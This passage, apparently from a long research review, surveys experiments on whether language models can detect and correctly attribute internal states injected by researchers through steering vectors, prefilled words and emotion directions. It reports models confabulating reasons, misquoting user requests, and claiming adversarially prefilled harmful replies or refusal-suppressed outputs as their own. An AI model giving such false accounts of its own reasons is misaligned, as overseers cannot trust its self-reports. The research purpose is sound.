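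Llama 3.1 8B has usable information about where the injection was, but its answer to the yes-or-no question doesn't reflect it. Godet suggests that the model detects the injection but has difficulty reporting it. Results from different layers complicate this explanation. Lindsey's model was best at reporting injections about two thirds of the way through its network, but the small Llama model can't locate injections at the same relative depth, so reporting an injection and locating it may rely on different abilities.

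Commenters on *Introspection via localization* wondered whether a vector might mark its sentence as the answer to any question. Godet replied that when he asked which sentence the model preferred, it chose the altered one no more often than chance. But when a commenter asked Qwen 2.5 14B about abstractness instead of injected thoughts, it picked out the altered sentence at least as well. The vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may well have made a sentence seem more abstract. A model can therefore find the altered sentence because it differs in some ordinary way, without detecting that a researcher tampered with it.

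An injection in an early layer might also work much like a change to the words. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* tests this with ten candidate words, one of which receives the injection. Three models picked out the injected word more often than the 10% expected by chance, even when the position labels were shuffled. When the experimenters replaced a candidate word with the name of the concept and injected nothing, the models rarely picked out that position. So an odd word in the text isn't enough to explain how the models find an injection.

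These results are good evidence that models have some information about injections. The evidence from yes-or-no questions is much weaker. In the small models, the answers may reflect only noise from steering. In Qwen3-235B, some "yes" answers probably come from bias and others from real detection, but nobody has measured the proportions well.

### How strength changes the report

Prediction 5 was that models would report medium-strength injections best. Lindsey's weak injections mostly led to denials, and detection succeeded most often at strengths of 2 and 4. At higher strengths, Opus 4.1 tended to lose track of the question. When "dust" was injected, it mentioned a faint speck of dust as though it could see one, and when "vegetables" was injected, it said that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". The best strength also varied between concepts, and some went undetected at strengths that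 were sufficient for others.

The models Lederman and Mahowald tested had different usable ranges of injection strength. Llama detected less than a quarter of injections at strengths from 3 to 6, even at its best layer, and at strength 11 its replies were almost completely incoherent when the injection was in the later layers. Qwen's replies became incoherent with later-layer injections at a strength of only 6. A fixed strength may also produce injections of different sizes at different layers of one model. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that concept vectors in Gemma 3 27B are about twenty times as long at layer 41 as at layer 21, so the same multiplier can add far more to the later layer.

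For some combinations of model and layer, there may be no injection strength that works. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports no successes by Lindsey's criteria in 400 injection trials with two concepts, "love" and "all caps", and no false positives in 80 trials. Below a strength of about 11, the model wrote coherently about something other than "all caps". Above that, it named the concept but mostly repeated the word "caps".

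The post tentatively concludes that the kind of introspection Lindsey studied depends on how Anthropic trains its models. This goes too far, because the experimenter injected at layer 84 in the main trials, and Lederman and Mahowald got some of their worst results from the same model at layers 70 and 80. Their lowest rate of correct naming was 0.7%, which would give only about three successes in 400 trials, and fewer with garbled replies counted as failures. The experimenter also used a compressed version of the model, which may have been more fragile.

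Prediction 5 therefore holds for complete reports, mostly because very strong vectors ruin the text. The tests with several sentences support it better, because the model only has to produce a number. In Godet's version, accuracy started at chance, rose as the vectors got stronger, and then fell.

Models can also compare the strengths of injections. Hahami and colleagues injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. With injections at layer 3, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the strengths were 3 and 7. It did worse with 3 and 5, as expected if it were sensing the size of the disturbance. Similarly, people's dial ratings followed their heart rates.

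The prediction also allowed for a range in which a model notices the state but mistakes its content, and Qwen seems to have one. With injections in early layers at strengths of 5 and 6, Qwen said "apple" over 85% of the time when it named the wrong concept. Its greater readiness to report an injection in itself than in another model was also clearest there, so its detections are most believable at about the same settings where its mistakes are most repetitive.

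### What the question gives away

In all these experiments, the researcher names the cause before asking about the state. This makes it hard to rule out the objection from Singh and colleagues that noticing anything odd would be enough for a model to answer yes. Localisation experiments have the same limit. The prompt in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) specifies that any change to the sentences is "not in their words, but in the model's internal processing of them". A correct answer then shows that the model can find the change, but doesn't show where the model would have thought it came from without being told.

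This design works well for detecting when a model misnames what was injected, but poorly for detecting when it attributes the injected state to the wrong cause, because the question already suggests the right one. Similarly, the patient who said she was laughing at a picture of a horse might have given a different explanation if her surgeons had asked each time whether they were making her laugh.

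Lindsey briefly tried a less leading question, which asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual but didn't mention injections. The model said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one, but its answer suggested that it had noticed the injected concept in only 2 of 50 trials. In one of them, with "amphitheaters" injected, it described its thoughts as echoing through concert halls "made of pure cognitive structure". It described the concept quite well but didn't suggest that anyone had put it there.

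## Experiments that vary what the model is told and what else could explain the state

Researchers can learn more about how a model explains an injected state by changing what they tell it beforehand or by causing the state in a different way. Schachter and Singer likewise varied what men knew about an injection they were given and the mood of the companion they waited with.

### Telling a model that it can introspect

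*Latent Introspection*, which first appeared in February 2026, reports the largest effect from changing what the model is told. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts, such as cats, love or death, into the middle third of the layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model. They steered the model only during the opening exchange, then asked whether it detected an injected thought. They began its reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

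When the prompt only described the experiment, the probability of "yes" averaged 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a text saying that the model may have heard that it can't introspect, but that this is incorrect. The text also explains how a transformer can read its stored activations from earlier words and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this text in the prompt, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

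A greater willingness to say yes can't explain this. Without the text, an injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 1.5. If the text had only raised the model's starting odds, an injection would have raised the rate of "yes" from 0.8% to about 1.2%. Instead, with the text, an injection multiplied the odds by about 82.

The researchers also ran the usual check with unrelated questions. Answers to obvious questions, such as whether the Earth is a planet, shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Answers to debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, shifted by up to 8 points. Answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with some background texts other than the introspection text, they shifted more than the answer about injections. Injections therefore seem to sway answers the model was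 already unsure about. But with the introspection text, the answer about injections shifted by 39.1 points, more than the answer to any of the other questions.

### Measuring information about the concept

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, plus "no injection", and asked which one they had injected. They shuffled the list between trials and read the model's preferences a little before the last layer, where the signal was strongest. They left out the "no injection" option and calculated the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice:

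I = H(choice) − H(choice | injected concept)

H measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term is our uncertainty about the model's choice before we learn which concept the researchers injected, and the second is our uncertainty afterwards. If the choice has nothing to do with the injection, the terms are equal and the result is 0. If the model always chooses correctly, the result is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

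The introspection text raised the result from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Gaining 0.61 bits is roughly like narrowing nine equally likely candidates to six, and gaining 1.05 bits is like narrowing them to a little over four. So the model had some information about the concept even without the text, although it almost always denied the injection.

But the information was very uneven across concepts. With the text, the model gave the right answer a probability of 99.7% for programming and 95.6% for truth, but only 0.4% for cats and 0.2% for bread. It also favoured "programming" whatever the researchers injected, giving it an average probability of 43%, so a coding model's near-perfect score on that concept is less impressive than it looks. Averaged over all nine concepts, the right answer got about 30%, compared with 11% by chance.

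### When the same text makes reports worse

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried four descriptions of the experiment, each either alone or with one of five background texts. They scored each combination by averaging the rate of "yes" after an injection and the rate of "no" without one, so guessing would score 50% on average. With a true description of the injection, the score was 70% with the introspection text and at most 57% with the other four texts, which were about gardening, about the history of introspection in psychology, poetic, or meaningless Latin filler. The introspection text's benefit therefore didn't come just from a longer prompt or a cheerful tone.

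In one version of the experiment, the researchers falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept, and asked whether it detected the fine-tuning. With the introspection text, the score was 84%, higher than with the true description. The model detected a real change but accepted the false cause given in the question.

The model also scored 84% when asked a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient, this time with the Latin filler. That question is easier because a model can answer it from the concept's effect without detecting that anyone injected it.

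Two larger models responded differently to the texts. Qwen2.5-72B scored 55% with the true description alone and between 79% and 94% when any of the texts was added, including the gardening advice. Llama-3.3-70B scored 75.2% with no text but 37.9% with the introspection text. With that text, it said yes on 97% of trials without an injection, and its score implies that it said yes on about 73% of trials with one.

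### Seven ways to ask

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues compared seven versions of the question on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. Lindsey's wording gave moderate detection rates and no false positives, and two other versions did too. One understated the injection rate as 20% and told the model to be conservative, and the other invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing.

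They also tried rewarding the model for detecting an injection but penalising it for mentioning any concept. Detection remained moderate, again with no false positives. This is good evidence against the idea that a steered model says yes only so that it can mention the injected concept, since mentioning it was penalised here.

Two other versions made both models worse at telling injection trials from ordinary ones, lowering detection and raising false positives. One didn't mention injections and asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, which gave it no specific cause to look for. The other gave hints, describing injected thoughts as strong associations or as something "on the tip of your tongue". The hints didn't help, possibly because these phrases come from human experience and may not accurately describe what an injection does to a model.

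Details that seem irrelevant can also change the answers. When the prompt called the trial "Trial 30" instead of giving it a number from 1 to 10, Gemma reliably reported a thought about apples. It also falsely reported detecting thoughts when the researchers wrote the experiment as a story or as a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob, perhaps because a detection is a natural next event in a story about detecting thoughts.

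### Informed and ignorant models

Schachter and Singer told the informed men what they would feel and that the shot would cause it. The introspection text differs because it argues that a model can detect an injection but doesn't describe what detecting one is like. The hints are closer to what the informed men were told, and they made reports worse.

In the adrenaline experiment, Schachter and Singer didn't tell any of the men who got salt water to expect a pounding heart, so they couldn't check whether the warning alone would make people report one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did include the introspection text on trials without an injection. Such a check is meant to catch problems like Llama's 97% false positive rate.

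Prediction 2 was that true information about the cause would improve reports. Information clearly has a large effect, and true information helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B distinguish the two kinds of trial. But a false description of the cause worked at least as well in that model, irrelevant text helped one larger model, and the same true text misled another. The prediction is therefore wrong as a general rule. Perhaps a prompt helps when it overcomes a model's tendency to deny internal states without making it answer yes by default.

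### A prompt that imitates an injection

In Lindsey's experiment, a model could answer correctly just by noticing something odd. In May 2026, Singh and colleagues tested for this by adding trials that used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without changing its activations. When the concept was rivers, for example, a long passage said that the model was obsessed with rivers, couldn't stop thinking about them and had to mention them in every response. The usual description of the experiment followed.

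At first the model had to choose between an injected thought and no injected thought. The table gives, for three of the models, the share of trials on which each reported an injection.

| Model | Nothing done | Real injection | "Obsessed" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma would pass Lindsey's test because it detected some injections and gave no false positives on ordinary trials. But it reported an injection over four times as often when the prompt had caused the state as when an injection had. With equal numbers of these two kinds of trial, only about 18% of its reports would be true. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which reproduced Lindsey's result more clearly, also labelled "obsessed" trials as injections.

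The answer options partly caused these mistakes. Something had obviously pushed the model towards rivers, and "injected thought" was the only answer that allowed for such an influence. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, manipulation of the prompt, and told the model that each kind of trial was equally likely.

With their main wording, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and leaned towards reporting injections, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma failed as well, and Llama-3.1-8B couldn't tell injections from prompts. Qwen2.5-72B hardly ever reported either. Llama-3.1-70B gave the most informative answers when the researchers presented the same task as a conversation:

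| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the "obsessed" prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, the model attributed the state to the prompt almost as often as to the injection. Its "prompt" answers were correct only 32% of the time, no better than guessing, but its "injection" answers were correct 58% of the time. It also answered "injection" over twice as often after a real injection as after the "obsessed" prompt. So the model may have some information about the source, but the evidence is weak because the rates varied widely between concepts and the researchers had chosen the layer and strength at which the model did best.

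Llama answered "nothing" on 55% of the "obsessed" trials, which is also strange because the prompt contained the manipulation. The model had to begin its reply with the number of its answer, so it couldn't reason first. A model could label these trials correctly just by reading the prompt carefully, so passing the test wouldn't show that it had examined its own activations, though failing does show that it confuses sources.

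### Is noticing something odd enough?

Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity could explain the reports without any monitoring of hidden states. They don't claim that the models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach models to distinguish the two kinds of trial.

The dispute is partly about definitions. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* uses Lindsey's criteria and treats anomaly detection as a possible first stage of introspection, while Singh and colleagues require the model to represent its own state as a state. They would consider a signal better evidence if the model also used it for other purposes, such as deciding how cautiously to answer, and if researchers could distinguish it from its usual trigger. For instance, if very large activations normally set off the signal, researchers could produce them without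 an injection and see whether the model still reports an injection.

The other part of the dispute is empirical. If models respond to any irregularity, a random vector of the same size should also trigger reports. *A mechanistic study* tested this with 180,000 random injections in each of three models, and asked the models which of ten words the researchers had altered.

| Model | Named a word after a random injection | Named a word with no injection |
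|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.6% | 6.7% |

Random vectors didn't increase reports, whereas the models picked the right word on 48% to 84% of the corresponding trials with concept vectors. Similarly, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 21.1 percentage points, and random vectors by 0.24.

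This rules out a detector that responds to any disturbance of a given size. The comparison in *A mechanistic study* is somewhat unfair, however, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that the models located best but didn't select the random vectors. More importantly, Singh's "obsessed" prompt, like a concept vector and unlike random noise, makes one topic prominent for no good reason. A model that detects out-of-place topics would respond to both concept vectors and the prompt but not to random vectors, which is roughly what these experiments found.

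The models in *A mechanistic study* rarely noticed a changed word in the text, but this is weak evidence against that explanation. The ten words were an arbitrary list, so hardly any word would have seemed out of place. Inserting the concept's name into an ordinary paragraph would be a better test.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that a prompt, like an injection, changes a model's activations. A model that mistakes a prompt's effect for an injection may have access to the changed state and be confused only about where it came from. Singh and colleagues accept that source confusion doesn't rule out a monitor. A real monitor could represent what a state is about without representing its origin, just as a man can feel his heart pounding while wrongly blaming his companion for it. Conversely, a simple detector could correctly identify the origin from some telltale sign of injection. The three-way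 test is therefore better evidence of misattribution than of a lack of introspection.

### Pictures, documents and requests

An image can be a more convincing alternative explanation for an injected state than a strange passage in the prompt. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected concepts into a model while it processed an image, then asked it to report separately what was in the image and what had been injected. They also added a second vector that made the model more likely to report injections.

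The effect of this second vector depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked about injected thoughts first, the vector raised the model's reports of injections from none to 80% of trials, and the model gave the right concept on 38.7%. With the researchers' standard prompt, the vector mostly produced false alarms, including reports of thoughts about apples and happiness. With an introduction based on Lindsey's, the model reported an injection on 39% of trials but correctly reported the injected thought on only 2.7%. On 49% of trials, it still listed the injected concept among the things it had seen in the picture, even though the vector had made it readier to report an injection.

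Models can sometimes keep track of a source better than this suggests. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a short document and factual questions, then asked whether each answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. They kept only the trials in which the model at first gave the expected answer and source. Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed the reported source. But when they replaced the stored activations for the question and answer with those from another run with the same wording, the reported source always changed to match the other run.

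So these models work out the source of an answer from something stored while they were answering, not by rereading the document, and researchers can alter what is stored. For example, a model reads that the capital of France is Tokyo, answers "Tokyo" and attributes the answer to the document. After Afendulev and colleagues steered the stored activations, the models attributed such answers to their own knowledge, though they could still quote the document. The stored information might record only that the document supported the answer, not that the model had used it. Either way, the models had a usable cue for distinguishing the document from their own knowledge, which often matters in ordinary text, but they may have no comparable cue for injections.

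An internal edit can change what a model treats as the user's request. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), models asked to write a haiku on one topic wrote a coherent haiku on another, then misquoted the request as though the user had chosen the new topic. Ordinary concept vectors didn't reproduce this effect, which came from a different kind of edit. Vectors strong enough to override the requested topic usually made the text repetitive. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and no special training in introspection, so larger models might detect the change.

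Prediction 3 was that models would attribute an injected state to a plausible rival cause. The results with pictures support it, as does Llama-3.1-70B, which tended to attribute real injections to the prompt. But when Lederman and Mahowald wrote the name of the concept into the conversation before injecting it, the models reported injections more often, the opposite of what the prediction implies. The word "Bread." on its own doesn't explain why a model would be thinking about bread, and their question offered injection as the only cause. A rival cause probably needs to be both believable and available as an answer. In the earlier example of "oceans" and sailing, a fair test would let the model choose between the injection and the conversation as the source.

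## Explanations given when the model has no hint of an injection

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a steered model without mentioning the steering in its prompt. Researchers had found a combination of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it, and they increased this activity. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the model, which stayed online for 24 hours. When a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it usually described itself as the bridge.

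The amplified feature changed how the model described itself, but a strong push towards mentioning the bridge is enough to explain that. A better test would ask the model why it did something and compare its answers with and without steering.

### A word the model did not choose

Among experiments of this kind, only Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" has a matching injection. The user shows the model a sentence, such as one about bees around a cherry tree, and asks it to say immediately what word it thinks about. Lindsey then writes the model's reply himself, which is called prefilling, and uses a random word. The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually call the word an accident.

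In the injection trials, Lindsey added the vector for the prefilled word only while the model read the sentence. The text of the conversation stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intentional more often. He tested 50 random pairs of sentence and word at five strengths and many layers, and another Claude model graded the answers. He shows the rates only in charts.

Three checks make the result more convincing. Lindsey also injected the vector for an unrelated word and measured the effect against whichever comparison produced fewer apologies, so a general disturbance can't explain the effect. Injecting the right vector later, while the model read the question about its intention, had no similar effect. He also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, because "bread" would be a sensible reply if the injection had made the model misread the sentence as one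 about bread.

The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, though many other Claude models showed some of it. These comparisons use the best layer and steering strength for each model, which probably exaggerates the effect, since the best of many noisy results tends to be partly due to luck.

The invented reasons are the most striking part of the experiment, but there is little evidence for them. In the "bread" example, Opus 4.1 recognised that its own explanation was bizarre and backed down. In another example, it found a more plausible reason and stuck to it. Lindsey counted both as claims of intention. In the 50-pair trials, he cut replies off after 20 tokens, which is enough to recognise an apology but leaves little room for a reason, so we don't know how often models make one up.

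Both possible answers to the question, that the model chose the word or that it said it by accident, are also slightly wrong, because Lindsey wrote the word. Even in its normal apology, the model accepts responsibility for a word someone else wrote.

The model's claim that it intended the word also has some basis. In a related experiment, Lindsey injected a concept over a sentence in the same way but let the model choose its own word. All the models chose words related to the injected concept much more often than the 10% expected by chance. The injection can therefore make a model more likely to say "bread", and the model's mistake is to attribute the word to this tendency. The patients made a similar mistake when a current made them want to move and they believed they had moved.

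### A false record or a less surprising word

Lindsey favors the explanation that the model checks a record of its earlier state. In this account, the model predicts what it will say as it reads the sentence, and these predictions remain in its stored activations. When the user asks about "bread", the model compares the word with those predictions. Lindsey suggests that attention heads, which fetch information from earlier positions, could make this comparison.

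On this account, the model reasons well from a false record of its own internal state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would say "bread" after a particular sentence once in 100,000 times, while someone inserting a random word would choose it once in 1,000 times. "Bread" is then 100 times more likely if someone inserted it than if the model produced it. If the injection raises the model's own probability of saying "bread" to 1 in 20, the word is 50 times more likely if the model produced it. A model that started with even odds between the two sources should therefore change its answer from "accident" to "intended".

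A simpler explanation is that the injection makes "bread" less surprising when the model reads it. Surprise is usually measured as

surprise = −ln P(word | everything before it)

With the numbers above, the injection lowers the surprise from 11.5 to 3.0. The word no longer stands out, so the model doesn't apologise for it. This doesn't require the model to check what it had planned to say.

Lindsey's controls don't distinguish between these explanations, because under both, a matching vector should work if injected before the word and fail if injected after it. The layer results don't settle the question either. Injections slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1 had the most effect on claims of intention, while those about two thirds of the way through had none. Yet the later layer worked best for getting the model to name an injected concept when it chose its own word. If only readiness to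 say a word mattered, the same layer should work for both. Lindsey interprets this difference as evidence that models use separate mechanisms to report a thought and to check whether they meant a word.

A better test would alter the record after the model has read the inserted word. By then the model will have computed how surprising the word was, so if the alteration still changes its answer, the answer must depend on the record.

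In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They used pairs of requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The model had to answer and then say whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. The experimenters could replace the stored activations for one request with those for the other.

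When the model had freely chosen a food, swapping in the stored activations for the haggis request could make it wrongly report a prefill. This worked for all eight pairs of requests, although the timing of the swap mattered for some. In the opposite test, the experimenters prefilled "Haggis is" after the open request. They ran this test on the five topics where the model reliably noticed such short prefills. Before the swap, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99%. Afterwards, the probability was below 1% for four topics and 16% for the fifth.

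The swap worked even when it was applied after the model had finished its answer, just before it judged whether the answer was its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey found directions in the activations that track surprise and uncertainty. Applying only the part of the swap along these directions didn't change the verdict, while applying the rest reproduced the full effect. This is strong evidence that surprise doesn't explain the verdict in this model.

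This result is weaker evidence that the model consults its intentions, because the swap also replaces the model's record of what the user asked. If the stored request is "Describe haggis", an answer about haggis looks natural and one about pizza looks strange. Anyone who read that request would draw the same conclusion without knowing what the model had planned.

An experiment combining the two designs is still missing. After the model had read "bread", researchers would add the bread vector to its stored activations for the sentence, then check that it could still repeat both the request and the sentence. If the model then said it had meant to write "bread", the best explanation would be a false record of its own intention. If it still apologised for the word, reduced surprise would probably explain Lindsey's original result.

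### How far the result extends

Follow-up studies on open models have mostly repeated Lindsey's question about injected thoughts. *Latent Introspection*, for instance, does not include the prefill test. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open models Lindsey's question about intention, word for word, but did not inject anything. Instead, they wrote the openings of harmful replies that the models would normally refuse to write. On average, the models said they had intended 25.3% of these replies.

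Models can also disown a reply without using any record of what they had planned to say. When Nguyen and colleagues suppressed the tendency to refuse in six of the models, the models became about as likely to claim the inserted replies as to claim their own. Some random changes to the models partly reproduced this effect, so refusal is probably not the whole explanation.

In a test closer to the "bread" example, the researchers started a reply with harmless text unrelated to the request. The Qwen models they tested claimed this text about as readily as their own replies, while two Gemma models still disowned it more often. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Three Qwen models that often disowned harmful replies almost always said no when asked whether anyone had tampered with them. Style may also be a clue. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in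 Large Language Models* that a mismatch in style helps newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 recognise inserted text.

A model can also attribute an altered state to something the user did. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, models whose internal representation of a request had been altered sometimes explained the mismatch as the user having changed their mind.

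Prediction 4 was that a model with no hint of an injection would attribute its state to the visible context or its own intention, but would disown a forced word if there was no matching injection. Lindsey's results support the prediction about intention and are the only ones that test it with and without the matching injection, but they come from one company's models and one wording of the question. The evidence that models use the visible context is weaker still and consists mostly of individual examples and the invented corrections by users. The prediction is probably right for Opus 4 and 4.1, but it is too early to apply it to language models in general.

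### Why models can report some causes accurately

Models do much better when researchers train a preference into them and ask what it is. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. Each option had five attributes, such as ceiling height and natural light, and the character chose the option with the higher score:

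score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

The x values describe the condo, and the weights w show how much Macbeth cares about each attribute. The researchers drew the weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data contained 50 choices per character but not the weights.

The researchers then used a new set of choices to estimate the weights each model was using. In separate conversations, they asked each model to imagine choosing as Macbeth and report its weights. The model couldn't see its earlier choices, so it couldn't work the weights out from them. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the estimated ones.

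| Reports compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the trained weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained only on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before that practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after that practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row shows that the models couldn't have guessed the trained weights from common sense. For the third row, the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. The last two rows use new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the models. Practice improved those reports too, which makes it less likely that the models had just memorised answers.

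Plunkett and colleagues accept that training on the choices might also have taught the models to describe the weights, which would be causal bypassing. Singh and colleagues raise a similar concern that fine-tuning in general may create a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a broader ability. The models might also have learned the weights as facts about Macbeth, which is not obviously the same as knowing their own reasons.

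In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) give some evidence about how these reports become accurate. They trained Qwen3-32B on similar choices, but not on reporting. Early in training, its choices already matched the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). Later, the first correlation had risen only to 0.92, while the second had risen to 0.83. By then, the learned preferences took effect five or six layers earlier in the network.

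Atkinson and colleagues suspect that for a model to report a preference accurately, the preference has to arise early enough in the network for the model's existing ability to describe things to draw on it. To test this, they trained only the early layers of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and its reports became much more accurate than when they trained all its layers. They also compared 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well but differed in the accuracy of their reports. In the more accurate models, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing overlapped more with those that mattered for reporting. This makes it more plausible that the reports depend on the preferences themselves, though all 64 models were built on two versions of Qwen3-32B.

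Whether a cause lies in a model's weights or in a vector that a researcher adds may not fully determine whether the model can report it. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning often has much the same effect as adding one constant steering vector. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a single vector can also recover a model's awareness of behaviour it learned in training. Both papers concern broad tendencies, however, and one constant vector could hardly account for 100 characters with different preferences.

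More importantly, the researchers asked different questions. Plunkett's models had to report how much an attribute mattered, which they could do from their present preferences. Lindsey's model had to say what had caused a particular word, which it could not reliably infer from its altered state. Plunkett and colleagues didn't ask their models where the preferences came from. If they had, a model that accurately reported a dislike of high ceilings might well have attributed it to heating costs, although the real cause was a random number.

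## Injected emotion: what models report and what they do

An injected emotion resembles adrenaline more closely than an injected concept such as bread does, because neither the emotion nor adrenaline has a topic. An emotion can affect whatever a model writes or chooses next, so researchers can detect its influence even if the model never mentions it. Experiments from the second half of 2026 injected pain, fear, sadness and a general pleasant-to-unpleasant direction. These often changed what the models did, but the models seldom reported them.

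### What a "pain" direction is

Researchers build emotion vectors much as Lindsey built the bread vector, by subtracting one average activation from another. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). Martorell and Bianchi point out that such representations follow the emotions of any character in a text, not only the model's own (*Don't Ask*, 2026). So a fear vector represents fear as something to read and write about, which leaves open whether adding it makes a model afraid in any sense.

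Pain is hard to isolate because it usually appears in text alongside fear, sadness and injury. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories described pain in a broad sense, which included grief, humiliation and repeated failure as well as physical pain. The other five each shared something with pain, such as a threat or a harmless bodily sensation. They added "I feel:" to each sentence, recorded the activation at the colon and computed

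v = average(pain sentences) − average(control sentences)

They then removed from v the directions in which the control sentences varied most. If v is (3, 4, 0) and the control sentences differ mainly in the second number, this leaves (3, 0, 0). The method gave a direction that separated pain from the controls in all 25 open models they tried.

How distinct the pain direction is from other bad states depends on how it is built. Its average cosine similarity (1 if two directions point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) is only 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion, but Tagliabue and colleagues had subtracted fearful and angry sentences to make it. When they subtracted neutral sentences for every direction instead, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77. The similarity with sadness is 0.38 even in the original construction.

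The name "pain vector" also fits the steered text only loosely. As the steering grew stronger, the models responded to neutral prompts about drawers and forms with vague discomfort, then statements such as "I am a failure", and finally repetition or nonsense. They rarely mentioned a body. Emilio Ferrara, who tested the same direction in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found no words for physical pain in 160 completions by Llama 3.1 8B. At a medium strength, 9 of 10 completions steered with the pain vector contained words such as "guilty" or "stupid".

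"Pain" here names a direction in a model's activations, and nobody has shown that a model feels it. Tagliabue and colleagues accept that the direction might make the model play a character in pain, or might act as a concept that the model applies to itself. But they found that it responds more when a user mistreats the model than when a user describes their own suffering. Ferrara got a more mixed result with identical insults aimed at the assistant, the user or a coworker. In the largest model he tested, insults aimed at the assistant registered most strongly in only 15 of 64 layers, and insults aimed at a coworker or the user registered most strongly in late layers.

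### Asking about the injected state

Ferrara added the pain vector while a model read an ordinary task and wrote its answer. In a new turn, he asked whether anything had changed and offered five descriptions: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing. In one wording of the question, he mentioned that researchers might have altered the model's activations. In another he mentioned an injected pattern, and in a third he just asked how the model felt. He tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of that Qwen model which Tagliabue and colleagues had fine-tuned to stop denying that it has feelings.

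His controls are stricter than those in most injection experiments. In sham runs, he followed the same procedure but injected no vector. He also injected random directions, rescaled to disturb the model's next-word probabilities as much as the pain vector did, to within 3%. A model responding only to the disruption would react to both the random directions and the pain vector.

The text-only control is the most important. Steering changes the model's answer to the task, and the model can infer from a gloomy answer that something was wrong with it. Ferrara therefore showed the model the same transcript, including the altered answer, without steering. Only what the steered model reports beyond this baseline can come from the injected state.

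He had six directions at four doses, which makes 24 conditions. With each condition reported both with the state and from the text alone, plus one sham, 120 tasks and three wordings gave

120 × 3 × (24 × 2 + 1) = 17,640 reports

for each version of a model, and 52,920 for the three versions together.

The models named the injected pain in only one of the 36 combinations of model, wording and dose. In that one, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 from the text alone. Across pain, fear and sadness, 106 of the 108 combinations had no trial in which the model identified the emotion correctly with the state injected but incorrectly from the text alone. The true rate of such trials is therefore below 2.5% in each of those 106 combinations, with 95% confidence.

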